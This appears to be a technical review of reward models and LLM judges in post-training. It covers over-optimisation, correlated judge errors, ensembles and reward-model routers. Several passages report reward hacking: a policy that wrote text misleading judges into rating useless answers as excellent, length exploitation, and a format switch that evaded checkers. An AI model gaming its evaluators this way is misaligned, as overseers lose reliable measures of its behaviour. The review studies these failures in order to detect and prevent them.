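A second model judge can fail along with the first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether judges that reason before scoring produce better policies. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from the Tulu 3 mixture on a 0–9 scale, which gave about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges.

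The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters because they required more compute, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO to match its scores. The researchers used the judges to train three policies (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) for up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

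Before training, the two kinds of judge looked much alike. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference score of policies trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Falls after an early peak |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Falls after an early peak |
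| Reasoning, 8B, without the imitation stage | 86.0 | Never gets high |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Climbs to a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Climbs to a high level |

Training with the judge that had the highest agreement led to over-optimisation, while training with the one that had the lowest produced policies that the reference judge rated highly. Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score of 9 from their training judge as their reference scores collapsed. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the collapse and let reference scores peak higher, but neither they nor KL penalties of four strengths prevented it. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, led to a milder decline.

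With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference score rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies were deceiving the reference judge. The Llama policy trained with the 4B judge no longer did what users asked. Across more than 100 answers the researchers inspected, it consistently wrote text that misled the judge into rating a useless reply as excellent. The judge's instructions already warned against answers written to win a high score, and several further changes to the instructions didn't help.

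The same deception worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Scores this high from an 8-billion-parameter model are reason enough to read its answers. The two Qwen policies did less well.

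The study shows that a small judge can learn a stronger judge's preferences well enough that a policy optimised heavily against the small judge also scores well with the stronger one. The small judge seems to pass on the stronger judge's weaknesses too. Training the small judge to imitate the stronger judge's reasoning was essential to the high scores, which may be why the policies found answers that fooled both judges. The study doesn't show that reasoning judges produce worse policies than non-reasoning ones, since neither kind had produced a good policy by the end. Reasoning judges needed more compute, and hosting them took as many GPUs as training the policy.

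### Checking one model judge with another

A second judge can't always reveal whether a policy is exploiting the training judge. If the second judge's score falls while the training score rises, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. But if both scores rise, the policy may be improving, or it may be exploiting both judges. Both scores rose in Liu and colleagues' runs, so checking only for diverging scores in a pilot would not have flagged their policies.

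A second judge from a different developer is safer than one related to the training judge, though the study didn't test this. Both of the deceived judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, come from OpenAI.

More judges add less evidence than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

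independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models, so a retrained copy of the same judge is a poor check.

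These figures come from ordinary answers. Training pushes a policy toward answers that its judge overrates, so the judges' shared errors could matter more during training. Human readers are the only check in the pilot that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so the team should keep them even when every model judge agrees.

### Whether a larger reward model helps

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* report of December 2025 compares scalar reward models of different sizes by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. Wang and colleagues built the reward models on Qwen2.5 versions with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The reward models' scores on the original RewardBench were fairly close, from 92.0 for the smallest to 95.2 for the largest.

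The policies differed more in how they improved. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, and it did noticeably worse on ArenaHard when the benchmark corrected for style. With the 72B model, answer length stayed much steadier, and the policy had the best style-corrected score. It also scored about 3% higher on AIME25, a competition mathematics benchmark, even though the preference training included no mathematics. Code scores varied by less than 1%.

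The 7B model also made training less stable. Three changes together extended stable training from 350 steps to 950: a KL penalty, averaging the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, and squeezing each reward into a range from −1 to 1. But part of the benefit was stylistic, since adding the last change raised the ArenaHard score from 48.7 to 50.8 while the style-corrected score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. With the 72B model, a run without the three changes did about as well as one with them.

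Unfamiliar prompts were another cause of collapse. The developers therefore trained the policy only on prompts from the reward model's own preference data.

A larger reward model is therefore worth trying if the pilot shows answers getting longer without getting better, but it may not prevent over-optimisation altogether. Gao and colleagues got higher gold scores with larger reward models, but Liu and colleagues' 14B non-reasoning judge only delayed the collapse. NVIDIA's main runs with the 72B model lasted about 800 steps, and longer runs might have exposed weaknesses in it too.

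### Warning signs and what to do about them

The evidence suggests that strengthening the KL penalty, which many teams will think of first when a pilot goes wrong, helps with unstable training but doesn't correct the judge. The penalty kept NVIDIA's runs from collapsing early, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had the same effect as stopping sooner, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments it didn't prevent exploitation at any strength they tried.

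Length penalties have a similar limit. The 2024 study of DPO-like methods found that correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and might have made it worse, perhaps because the policy can exploit another feature that the judge overrates.

Changing the reward during training can slow exploitation. Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so the policy couldn't rely on any one criterion. Late in training, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from the second judge by up to 7 points on science and 2 on medicine. The peak score rose much less, so a team that already stops training at the peak has less to gain.

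The first three signs below, and a collapse in training, are reasons to stop immediately. The other signs are reasons to read more answers of that preference type before continuing.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The training score rises while the second judge's score falls at two or more checkpoints | The policy is exploiting the training judge | Go back to the checkpoint where the second judge's score peaked, and fix or replace the training judge |
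| Both scores jump suddenly, or a small model matches far stronger ones | The policy may have found answers that fool both judges | Read answers from before and after the jump, and ignore both scores until people confirm the gain |
| Nearly every answer gets the top training score | The judge can no longer tell the answers apart | Stop, since further training adds little, and use a more demanding judge |
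| Answers grow longer or keep reaching the length limit | The judge rewards length, or cut-off answers are distorting the scores | Compare answers of similar length, then try a larger reward model or add pairs in which the shorter answer wins |
| Refusals of harmless prompts increase | The safety judge rewards caution too freely | Add harmless lookalikes to the judge's training data or instructions, and rerun that part of the pilot |
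| Answers to different prompts share the same opening or headings | A template satisfies generic criteria | Make the criteria specific to each prompt, or vary which ones count at each step |
| Much of the gain disappears when another model paraphrases the answers | The judge rewards wording more than content | Retrain the judge on pairs that differ in content but not in style |
| Judges with the rubric prefer the new policy, and judges without it prefer the old one | The rubric omits something that matters | Add penalties for errors, padding and irrelevant material |
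| Rewards swing widely or training collapses | The judge's scores are noisy, or the prompts are unfamiliar to it | Limit the range of the rewards, add a KL penalty, and remove prompts unlike the judge's training data |

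## Combining or switching between several reward models

If a pilot shows that a judge works well for some preference types and badly for others, the team can add more judges and use them in one of two ways. An ensemble runs several reward models on every answer and combines their scores, mainly to protect against a policy that exploits one model's mistakes. A router picks one reward model from a pool for each prompt, pair or batch. Routers are meant to use each model where it is strongest.

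### Ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores that several reward models give an answer:

mean = average of the scores

worst case = lowest of the scores

uncertainty-weighted = average of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

The variance measures how much the models' scores differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that difference. For preference pairs, a team can also take a majority vote, or weight each pair by the share of models that agree on the winner. A pair on which three of four models agree would then get three-quarters the weight of a unanimous one.

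In the invented example below, three reward models score three answers, and λ is 0.5. Answer A is good, while B and C are bad, but one model overrates B and all three overrate C.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.5, 3.0 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Worst case | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 1.00 | 0.58 | 2.00 |
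| Votes against answer A | | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Averaging the scores ranks B above A because one mistaken score is large enough to outweigh the other two. The other rules rank A above B, and no rule rejects C.

The mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules need scores on a common scale, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. If one model scores every answer to a prompt near 2 and another scores them all near −7, the worst-case rule always uses the second model's score, and the first has no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. A team that downloads finished models can instead standardise each model's scores across the answers to each prompt.

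### What ensembles prevent and what they miss

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of experiment as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, and flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. They then used ensembles of these models to select answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy or to train it.

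With best-of-N, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced over-optimisation, but they needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers. Adding a fourth member to a three-member ensemble helped, but adding a fifth made little difference.

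The cautious rules worked because they discouraged answers that only some members overrated. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the reward was their mean, because the policy was finding such answers. Under the uncertainty-weighted rule, the variance grew by about 20%.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs. But when the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

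Reward model ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one, and both kinds beat single reward models. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

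Judges from different laboratories share errors too. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two policies to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and used LLM judges to decide which answers were right. To discourage guessing, they made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The Llama policy correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, but one judge rejected eleven of those answers. On questions outside the training set, the trained policy then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before.

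A majority vote of five judges hardly helped. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and policies trained with it still refused 85% to 95% of the capitals. The vote's strictness explains part of this, since random rejections that produced the same overall rate of "I don't know" made the Llama policy stop answering for 50% of the capitals. The rest is explained by the judges' tendency to reject the same correct answers. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

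*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested averaging in a full training run. It averaged the verdicts of four language models, including the policy itself, on answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the averaged reward kept rising. Correlated errors limit what extra members can add, as they do with extra judges in a pilot, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point. A team should therefore choose members that fail on different pairs in its local test, even if one of them is slightly less accurate.

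### The cost of an ensemble and cheaper versions

An ensemble of four reward models scores every answer four times and keeps four models in memory. If a training step takes 80 seconds for writing answers and updating the policy, and 20 seconds for scoring with one model, running four models in sequence lengthens the step from 100 seconds to 160. Running them in parallel avoids the added time but requires more GPUs.

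*UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less compute. Several small output layers can share one large model, or each member can have its own low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. One comparison that the paper cites found adapters more effective against reward hacking. Developers can also average the weights of several reward models into one, which then takes no more compute to run than any of them. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single trained reward model instead of an ensemble. All these designs save compute by sharing a pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that they also share its errors.

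Merging can also give a reward model domain knowledge without new preference pairs. DogeRM (2024) averages the weights of a general reward model with those of a language model fine-tuned for a domain such as mathematics. The two models must have the same architecture. RM-OPD also produces a single model, but does so by further training.

### Routing as a bandit problem

A router calls only one reward model per answer, but it has to choose which one. Researchers treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull reveals something about only that machine, so the gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying others that might pay better.

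Here each reward model is a slot machine, and each pull uses that model to label some answers. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets some information before each pull. A router gets an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the prompt or the pair. It can then learn that one reward model works better on mathematics and another on stories.

The score for a router's choice of reward model is harder to define. Ideally it would be 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, but if a team knew which labels were correct, it wouldn't need a reward model. The two main routers for reward models use the policy's training loss instead.

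### LASeR

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, choose one reward model for each batch of 16 prompts. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy reads the prompts, and the router averages its embeddings of them into a context, c.
2. A rule called LinUCB picks a reward model.
3. The policy writes 30 answers to each prompt. The chosen model scores them, and the scores determine the winners in ten preference pairs per prompt.
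4. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO. For reasoning tasks, an extra term also makes the chosen answers more probable.
5. The router turns the training loss into a payout between 0 and 1, with a lower loss giving a higher payout, and updates its record of the chosen model.

For each reward model k, LinUCB computes

c · θ_k + α √(cᵀ A_k⁻¹ c)

and picks the model with the highest total. The first term predicts the payout from the context. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when the router has rarely used the model on similar prompts, and α sets its size. After a payout r, the router adds ccᵀ to A_k and rc to a second record, b_k, and recalculates θ_k as A_k⁻¹b_k.

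As a simplified case, suppose the context is always 1, α is 1, and each model's record starts at A = 1 and b = 0. The router has used model X 15 times and model Y three times, with an average bandit reward of 0.6 for both.

| | A | b | Predicted payout | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 16 | 9.0 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Y | 4 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Y, after two more payouts of 0.2 | 6 | 2.2 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

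The router picks Y because it has less data on it. After two poor results, Y's total falls below X's and the router switches back to X.

Nguyen and colleagues tested LASeR on Llama-3-8B with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters. These were chat models, and an answer's score was the probability the model gave it. The tests covered commonsense reasoning (StrategyQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU).

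| Method | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of reward model | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.74 |
| Single model with the best RewardBench score | 84.29 | 73.16 | 67.15 | 74.87 |
| Single model with the best results | 84.79 | 73.07 | 67.53 | 75.13 |
| Ensemble, average score | 82.96 | 70.94 | 67.04 | 73.65 |
| Ensemble, pairs with the most agreement | 84.03 | 73.85 | 68.35 | 75.41 |
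| LASeR | 85.96 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 76.32 |
| LASeR with Exp3, which ignores the prompt | 85.58 | 75.04 | 68.56 | 76.39 |
| LASeR with a router trained earlier and frozen | 85.78 | 74.58 | 68.37 | 76.24 |

LASeR's headline leads are 1.45 points over the single model ranked best on the leaderboard and 2.67 over an ensemble. Its lead is 1.19 points over the single model that turned out best in training, and 0.91 over the stronger ensemble. Across five random seeds, LASeR beat the leaderboard's best model on all three tests with little variation, so luck in training doesn't explain the lead, but the choice of test questions still could. If the scores are treated as independent, 1.19 points is only about 1.2 standard errors, though a paired test might give more.

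The last two rows of the table raise doubts about why LASeR works. Exp3, a bandit rule that doesn't use the prompt, did as well as LinUCB, so the gain on these tasks can't depend on matching reward models to individual prompts. It seems to come from using several models while favouring those with higher bandit rewards. A router trained on another dataset and then frozen also did about as well, so continued learning added little.

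The WildChat results are better evidence that the router matches reward models to kinds of prompt. It used the Qwen reward model for about half the mathematics prompts and much less for creative writing. The policy trained with LASeR won 56.34% of comparisons against the one trained with the leaderboard's best model, and 72.69% against the one trained with the average-score ensemble. But the researchers had sorted these prompts so that each batch contained only one category. A team that has sorted its prompts this way could also assign a reward model to each category by hand.

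### BayesianRouter

In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu try to fix three weaknesses in LASeR. LASeR uses one reward model for a whole batch, it starts with no knowledge of the models, and in their tests LinUCB often settled on one model after a few batches. Their method, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair of answers and learns in two stages.

The offline stage uses 50,402 labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench. Wu and Lu run all the reward models on every pair and record which ones pick the right answer. A small language model with 135 million parameters then learns to turn a prompt and its two answers into an embedding, h. The router also learns a list of weights for each reward model. Multiplying h by these weights gives that model's ability score for the pair. The router learns the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss from cases where one reward model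 was right and another wrong. Another output predicts whether each reward model will be right, so the router also learns from pairs where the models agree.

The online stage runs during DPO training and uses Thompson sampling. The router keeps a best guess and an uncertainty for each reward model's weights, with the offline weights as the starting guesses (the prior). For each pair, it draws random weights for every model from the distributions these define and picks the model whose drawn weights give the highest score. A model with a lower expected score but high uncertainty is still chosen sometimes.

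Suppose the router must choose between the two models in its pool, Skywork and GRM, for a mathematics pair. The numbers are invented, except for the prior variance of 0.02 and the payout noise of 1, which are Wu and Lu's settings. To keep the arithmetic simple, h is the single number 1.

- The offline stage gives Skywork an expected payout of 0.60 and GRM 0.50. With a variance of 0.02 each, GRM has about a 31% chance of the higher draw.
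- This time the router draws 0.52 for Skywork and 0.61 for GRM, so GRM labels the pair.
- The policy trains on the label, and the loss gives a payout of 1.0. GRM's expected payout becomes (50 × 0.50 + 1.0) / 51 = 0.51.

The 50 is 1 divided by 0.02, so the prior counts as much as 50 observed payouts. If GRM's payouts averaged 0.9 from the start, it would need 17 of them to overtake Skywork's 0.60.

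The combination is questionable in one respect, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, while the router's rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the offline scores for two models were 3 and 2, every reward would pull the chosen model's estimate down towards 1 or below, and the router could stop choosing a good model just because it had chosen that model often.

### Testing the routers' claims

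Wu and Lu compared the methods using four small reward models and a Llama 3 policy. The results below are win rates against the untrained policy for the first three tests and accuracy for the last two.

| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each test | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| Majority vote | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
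| Ensemble weighted by agreement | 61.74 | 56.25 | 63.60 | 74.30 | 56.43 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

In Wu and Lu's experiments, LASeR did worse than the best single reward model on all five tests, which contradicts the LASeR paper's results. Wu and Lu used different reward models and had a reason to favor their own method, but their result at least shows that LASeR's advantage depends on which reward models it chooses from.

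BayesianRouter beat the best single model on all five tests, by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval-2 and 1.1 on GSM8K. The best single model varied, with GRM-Llama3.2-3B ahead on AlpacaEval-2 and a 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model ahead on GSM8K, so a team using one model would have had to guess the right one for each test. But the leads are small, about 11 of 805 prompts on AlpacaEval-2 and 15 of 1,319 problems on GSM8K, both less than one standard error. The first three tests also share one trained policy, so they aren't independent confirmations.

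A more direct check is how often the router's chosen model labels a pair correctly. On new pairs from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets it learned from, the offline router scored 90.31%, compared with 81.43% for the best single model. Very little of this advantage carried over to the RewardBench 2 pairs, which it had not trained on. There it scored 87.92% against the best single model's 87.65%, a lead of 8 pairs out of 2,939. Adding the online stage raised the router's score to 88.23%.

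A simple rule, using the best single model for each category, would have done better on the RewardBench 2 pairs. The published percentages imply how many pairs each category contains, so the rule's score can be calculated.

| Category | Pairs | Best single model | Correct | GRM-Llama3.2-3B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 957 | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 807 | 807 |
| Precise instructions | 282 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 200 | 193 |
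| Mathematics | 372 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 335 | 302 |
| Safety | 1,000 | GRM-gemma2-2B | 976 | 960 |
| Focus | 328 | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 314 | 314 |
| Total | 2,939 | | 2,632 (89.6%) | 2,576 (87.7%) |

This rule has an unfair advantage because it picks the winners after seeing the results. But most of its gain comes from mathematics, where the Skywork model's lead is large. Sending only the mathematics pairs to Skywork and everything else to GRM-Llama3.2-3B gives 88.8%, which is still above BayesianRouter's score.

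### Learning from the training loss

A policy can reach a low training loss on wrong labels if they are easy to learn. For example, a reward model that always preferred the shorter answer would produce very easy labels. A reward model that shares the policy's mistakes would also produce a low loss, because its labels would match the policy's existing preferences.

Nguyen and colleagues defend the signal by arguing that a fine-tuned policy can already partly distinguish good answers from bad ones. On RewardBench pairs, Llama-3-8B usually gave the better answer a slightly higher probability, so correct labels should be somewhat easier for it to learn. They also tried a signal based on the known answers, the accuracy of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. This averaged 73.87 on the reasoning tasks, lower than choosing reward models at random. One possible reason is that this signal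 is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong, which gives the router nothing to learn from.

Wu and Lu support their approach with a test on the RewardBench 2 pairs, where they could check every label. They compared the loss from the chosen model's label with the average loss across all four models' labels for the same pair. A router that learned from this comparison labelled 87.72% of pairs correctly, against 84.48% for random choice, so the loss carries some information about correctness. However, the comparison requires running every model, which routing is meant to avoid. BayesianRouter uses a signal that takes less compute. It compares the loss with the batch average, so a model can look bad because it happened to get hard pairs. Without the offline prior, a router using this signal reached 85.68%, 2 points below the best single model.

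The loss is therefore a weak guide that works best as a small correction to knowledge from labelled pairs. A team that uses such a router should keep a labelled sample to check whether the router's choices become more accurate during training. It should also avoid reward models built on the policy, since Nguyen and colleagues warn that self-preference could lead the router to favour them.

### An agent that picks or writes the judge

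*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bandit with an agent powered by GPT-5. The agent's library starts with one general reward model, Skywork-V2. For each prompt, the agent decides whether the library has a suitable tool. If not, it searches Hugging Face for a specialised reward model or writes a checking program in Python, then tests the new tool and adds it to the library.

To test the agent's choices, the researchers had it pick from 50 reward models for about 400 RewardBench 2 items. They converted each model's scores for an item's four answers into probabilities, and the model passed the item if the right answer's probability was above one half.

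| Method | Items passed |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 78.39% |
| Best single model | 87.19% |
| Average of the top 2 models' scores | 87.44% |
| Average of all 50 models' scores | 51.51% |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 88.19% |
| Agent using GPT-5.1 | 90.44% |
| Perfect choice every time | 93.47% |

The best agent beats the best single model by 13 items. Even a perfect choice of reward model for each item fails 26 items, so the agent and the single model must both fail those, and they can differ on at most 37 others. The lead is therefore at least 2.1 standard errors by the paired test. However, the agent used a stronger language model than any reward model in the pool, and its lead shrank to 4 items with GPT-4o. Averaging all 50 models gave a poor result, which shows how much weak members and mismatched scales can damage an ensemble.

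Feng and colleagues then trained two policies, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO for 80 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. Both policies had their highest average scores when trained on the agent's rewards, at 41.7 for Llama and 47.2 for Qwen, compared with 39.9 and 45.9 with GPT-5 as the judge. The mathematics results are a reason to interpret these averages cautiously.

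| Source of reward | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.5 | 49.8 | 32.0 | 19.8 |
| Skywork-V2 | 11.3 | 47.6 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| Seed-X, a translation reward model | 1.2 | 42.2 | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 72.0 | 43.2 | 92.0 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rules by domain | 42.4 | 40.0 | 95.3 | 53.8 |
| RLAR | 73.6 | 54.6 | 93.7 | 59.8 |

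Qwen's zeros reflect the format of its answers rather than a loss of arithmetic ability. The prompts told the policy to mark its final answer one way for GSM8K and another for MATH. Feng and colleagues found that the policies had started using the MATH format for both, so the GSM8K checker detected no answers. They call this reward hacking, since the reward models didn't penalise the wrong format. The same problem makes the gains hard to interpret. The best MATH score came from a reward model for translation, which is unlikely to be a good judge of competition mathematics, and much of the rise in the other Qwen scores may also reflect format.

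The most informative row is the one for fixed rules, which reward mathematics by exact match with the known answer, as the test does, and code by unit tests. These rules gave Qwen its highest GSM8K score but cut Llama's from 60.5 to 42.4. The reward for mathematics was correct, so something else in the training must have hurt Llama, perhaps the mixture of tasks or the training settings. Llama's average answer also halved in length, so it may have stopped writing out its reasoning. The damage in the other rows therefore can't all come from a poor choice of reward model, and RLAR's lead over them doesn't measure the value of routing alone. The agent's tools could also use reference answers, which ordinary scalar reward models don't.

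The agent's programs also need checking. Of the 118 it wrote, 112 ran without errors, but a program can run and still reward the wrong thing. In an analysis of more than 8,000 training samples, reward models handled 96.4% of the calls, and Skywork-V2 alone handled 52.5%. That analysis seems to cover a different mixture of tasks, since half of the prompts in the main runs were mathematics or code. It still suggests that an elaborate selection system may use one good model most of the time.

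### What each arrangement costs

Routing reduces the number of reward model calls but doesn't necessarily reduce memory use. When Wu and Lu tested BayesianRouter with a pool of eight reward models, seven of their eight GPUs held reward models and one trained the policy. Training was slower than with the fastest single model but faster than with a majority vote or the slowest single model. LASeR can load one model at a time because it uses the same model for a whole batch. The table assumes a pool of four reward models.

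| Arrangement | Calls per answer or pair | Models in memory | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1 | None |
| Ensemble | 4 | 4 | Putting scores on a common scale; about twice LASeR's training time in Nguyen and colleagues' test |
| Merged model | 1 | 1 | Members must share an architecture |
| Fixed rules by domain | 1 | Up to 4 | Sorting the prompts |
| LASeR | 1 | 1 to 4 | 1.3 seconds per batch, beside 36.4 for the policy's own computation |
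| BayesianRouter | 1 | 4 | Thousands of labelled pairs, with every reward model run on each |
| RLAR | 1, plus the agent's calls | As many as the agent adds | 23.7 million API tokens for 80 steps, and people to inspect the tools |

RLAR's 72 GPU hours are low only compared with using GPT-5 to judge every answer, which took 288 GPU hours and about 120 million tokens.

### Choosing between one model, fixed rules and a router

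The labelled pairs from the local test can show whether a second reward model is worth having. The team uses half of the pairs to find the best single model overall and the best model for each preference type. It then compares the single model with the per-type models on the other half, weighting each type by its share of the training prompts. If the difference is no larger than chance would produce, the single model is the better choice because it is cheaper and its scores share a scale. The difference will often be this small once verifiers score the checkable prompts, since much of the disagreement between reward models is about mathematics.

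Fixed rules by domain are worth the effort when different models are clearly better on different types of prompts and the team can sort its prompts reliably. The rules need no training, and when a policy goes wrong, the team can immediately see which judge was responsible. The RewardBench 2 calculation suggests that fixed rules can achieve more of the available gain than a learned router does.

A learned router makes sense when prompts don't fall into clear types, or when the best model changes from prompt to prompt within a type. It needs a few thousand labelled pairs from the team's own prompts, because BayesianRouter's large advantage appeared only on data like its training data. The bandit stage is optional, so a team can test the offline router alone first. An agent like RLAR's is more useful for a mixture with many unfamiliar tasks, where finding or writing suitable judges by hand would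 take too long.

A worst-case or uncertainty-weighted ensemble is a reasonable fix for a preference type if the pilot shows the policy exploiting one reward model and other models score the exploiting answers low. Adding models that score those answers just as highly will not help.

With any form of switching, the same reward model should score all the answers in a GRPO group. If different models score answers in the same group, training will treat differences between their scales as differences in quality. PPO also compares scores across prompts, so it needs the models' scores to be on a common scale. Wu and Lu tested BayesianRouter only with DPO, where this problem doesn't arise.
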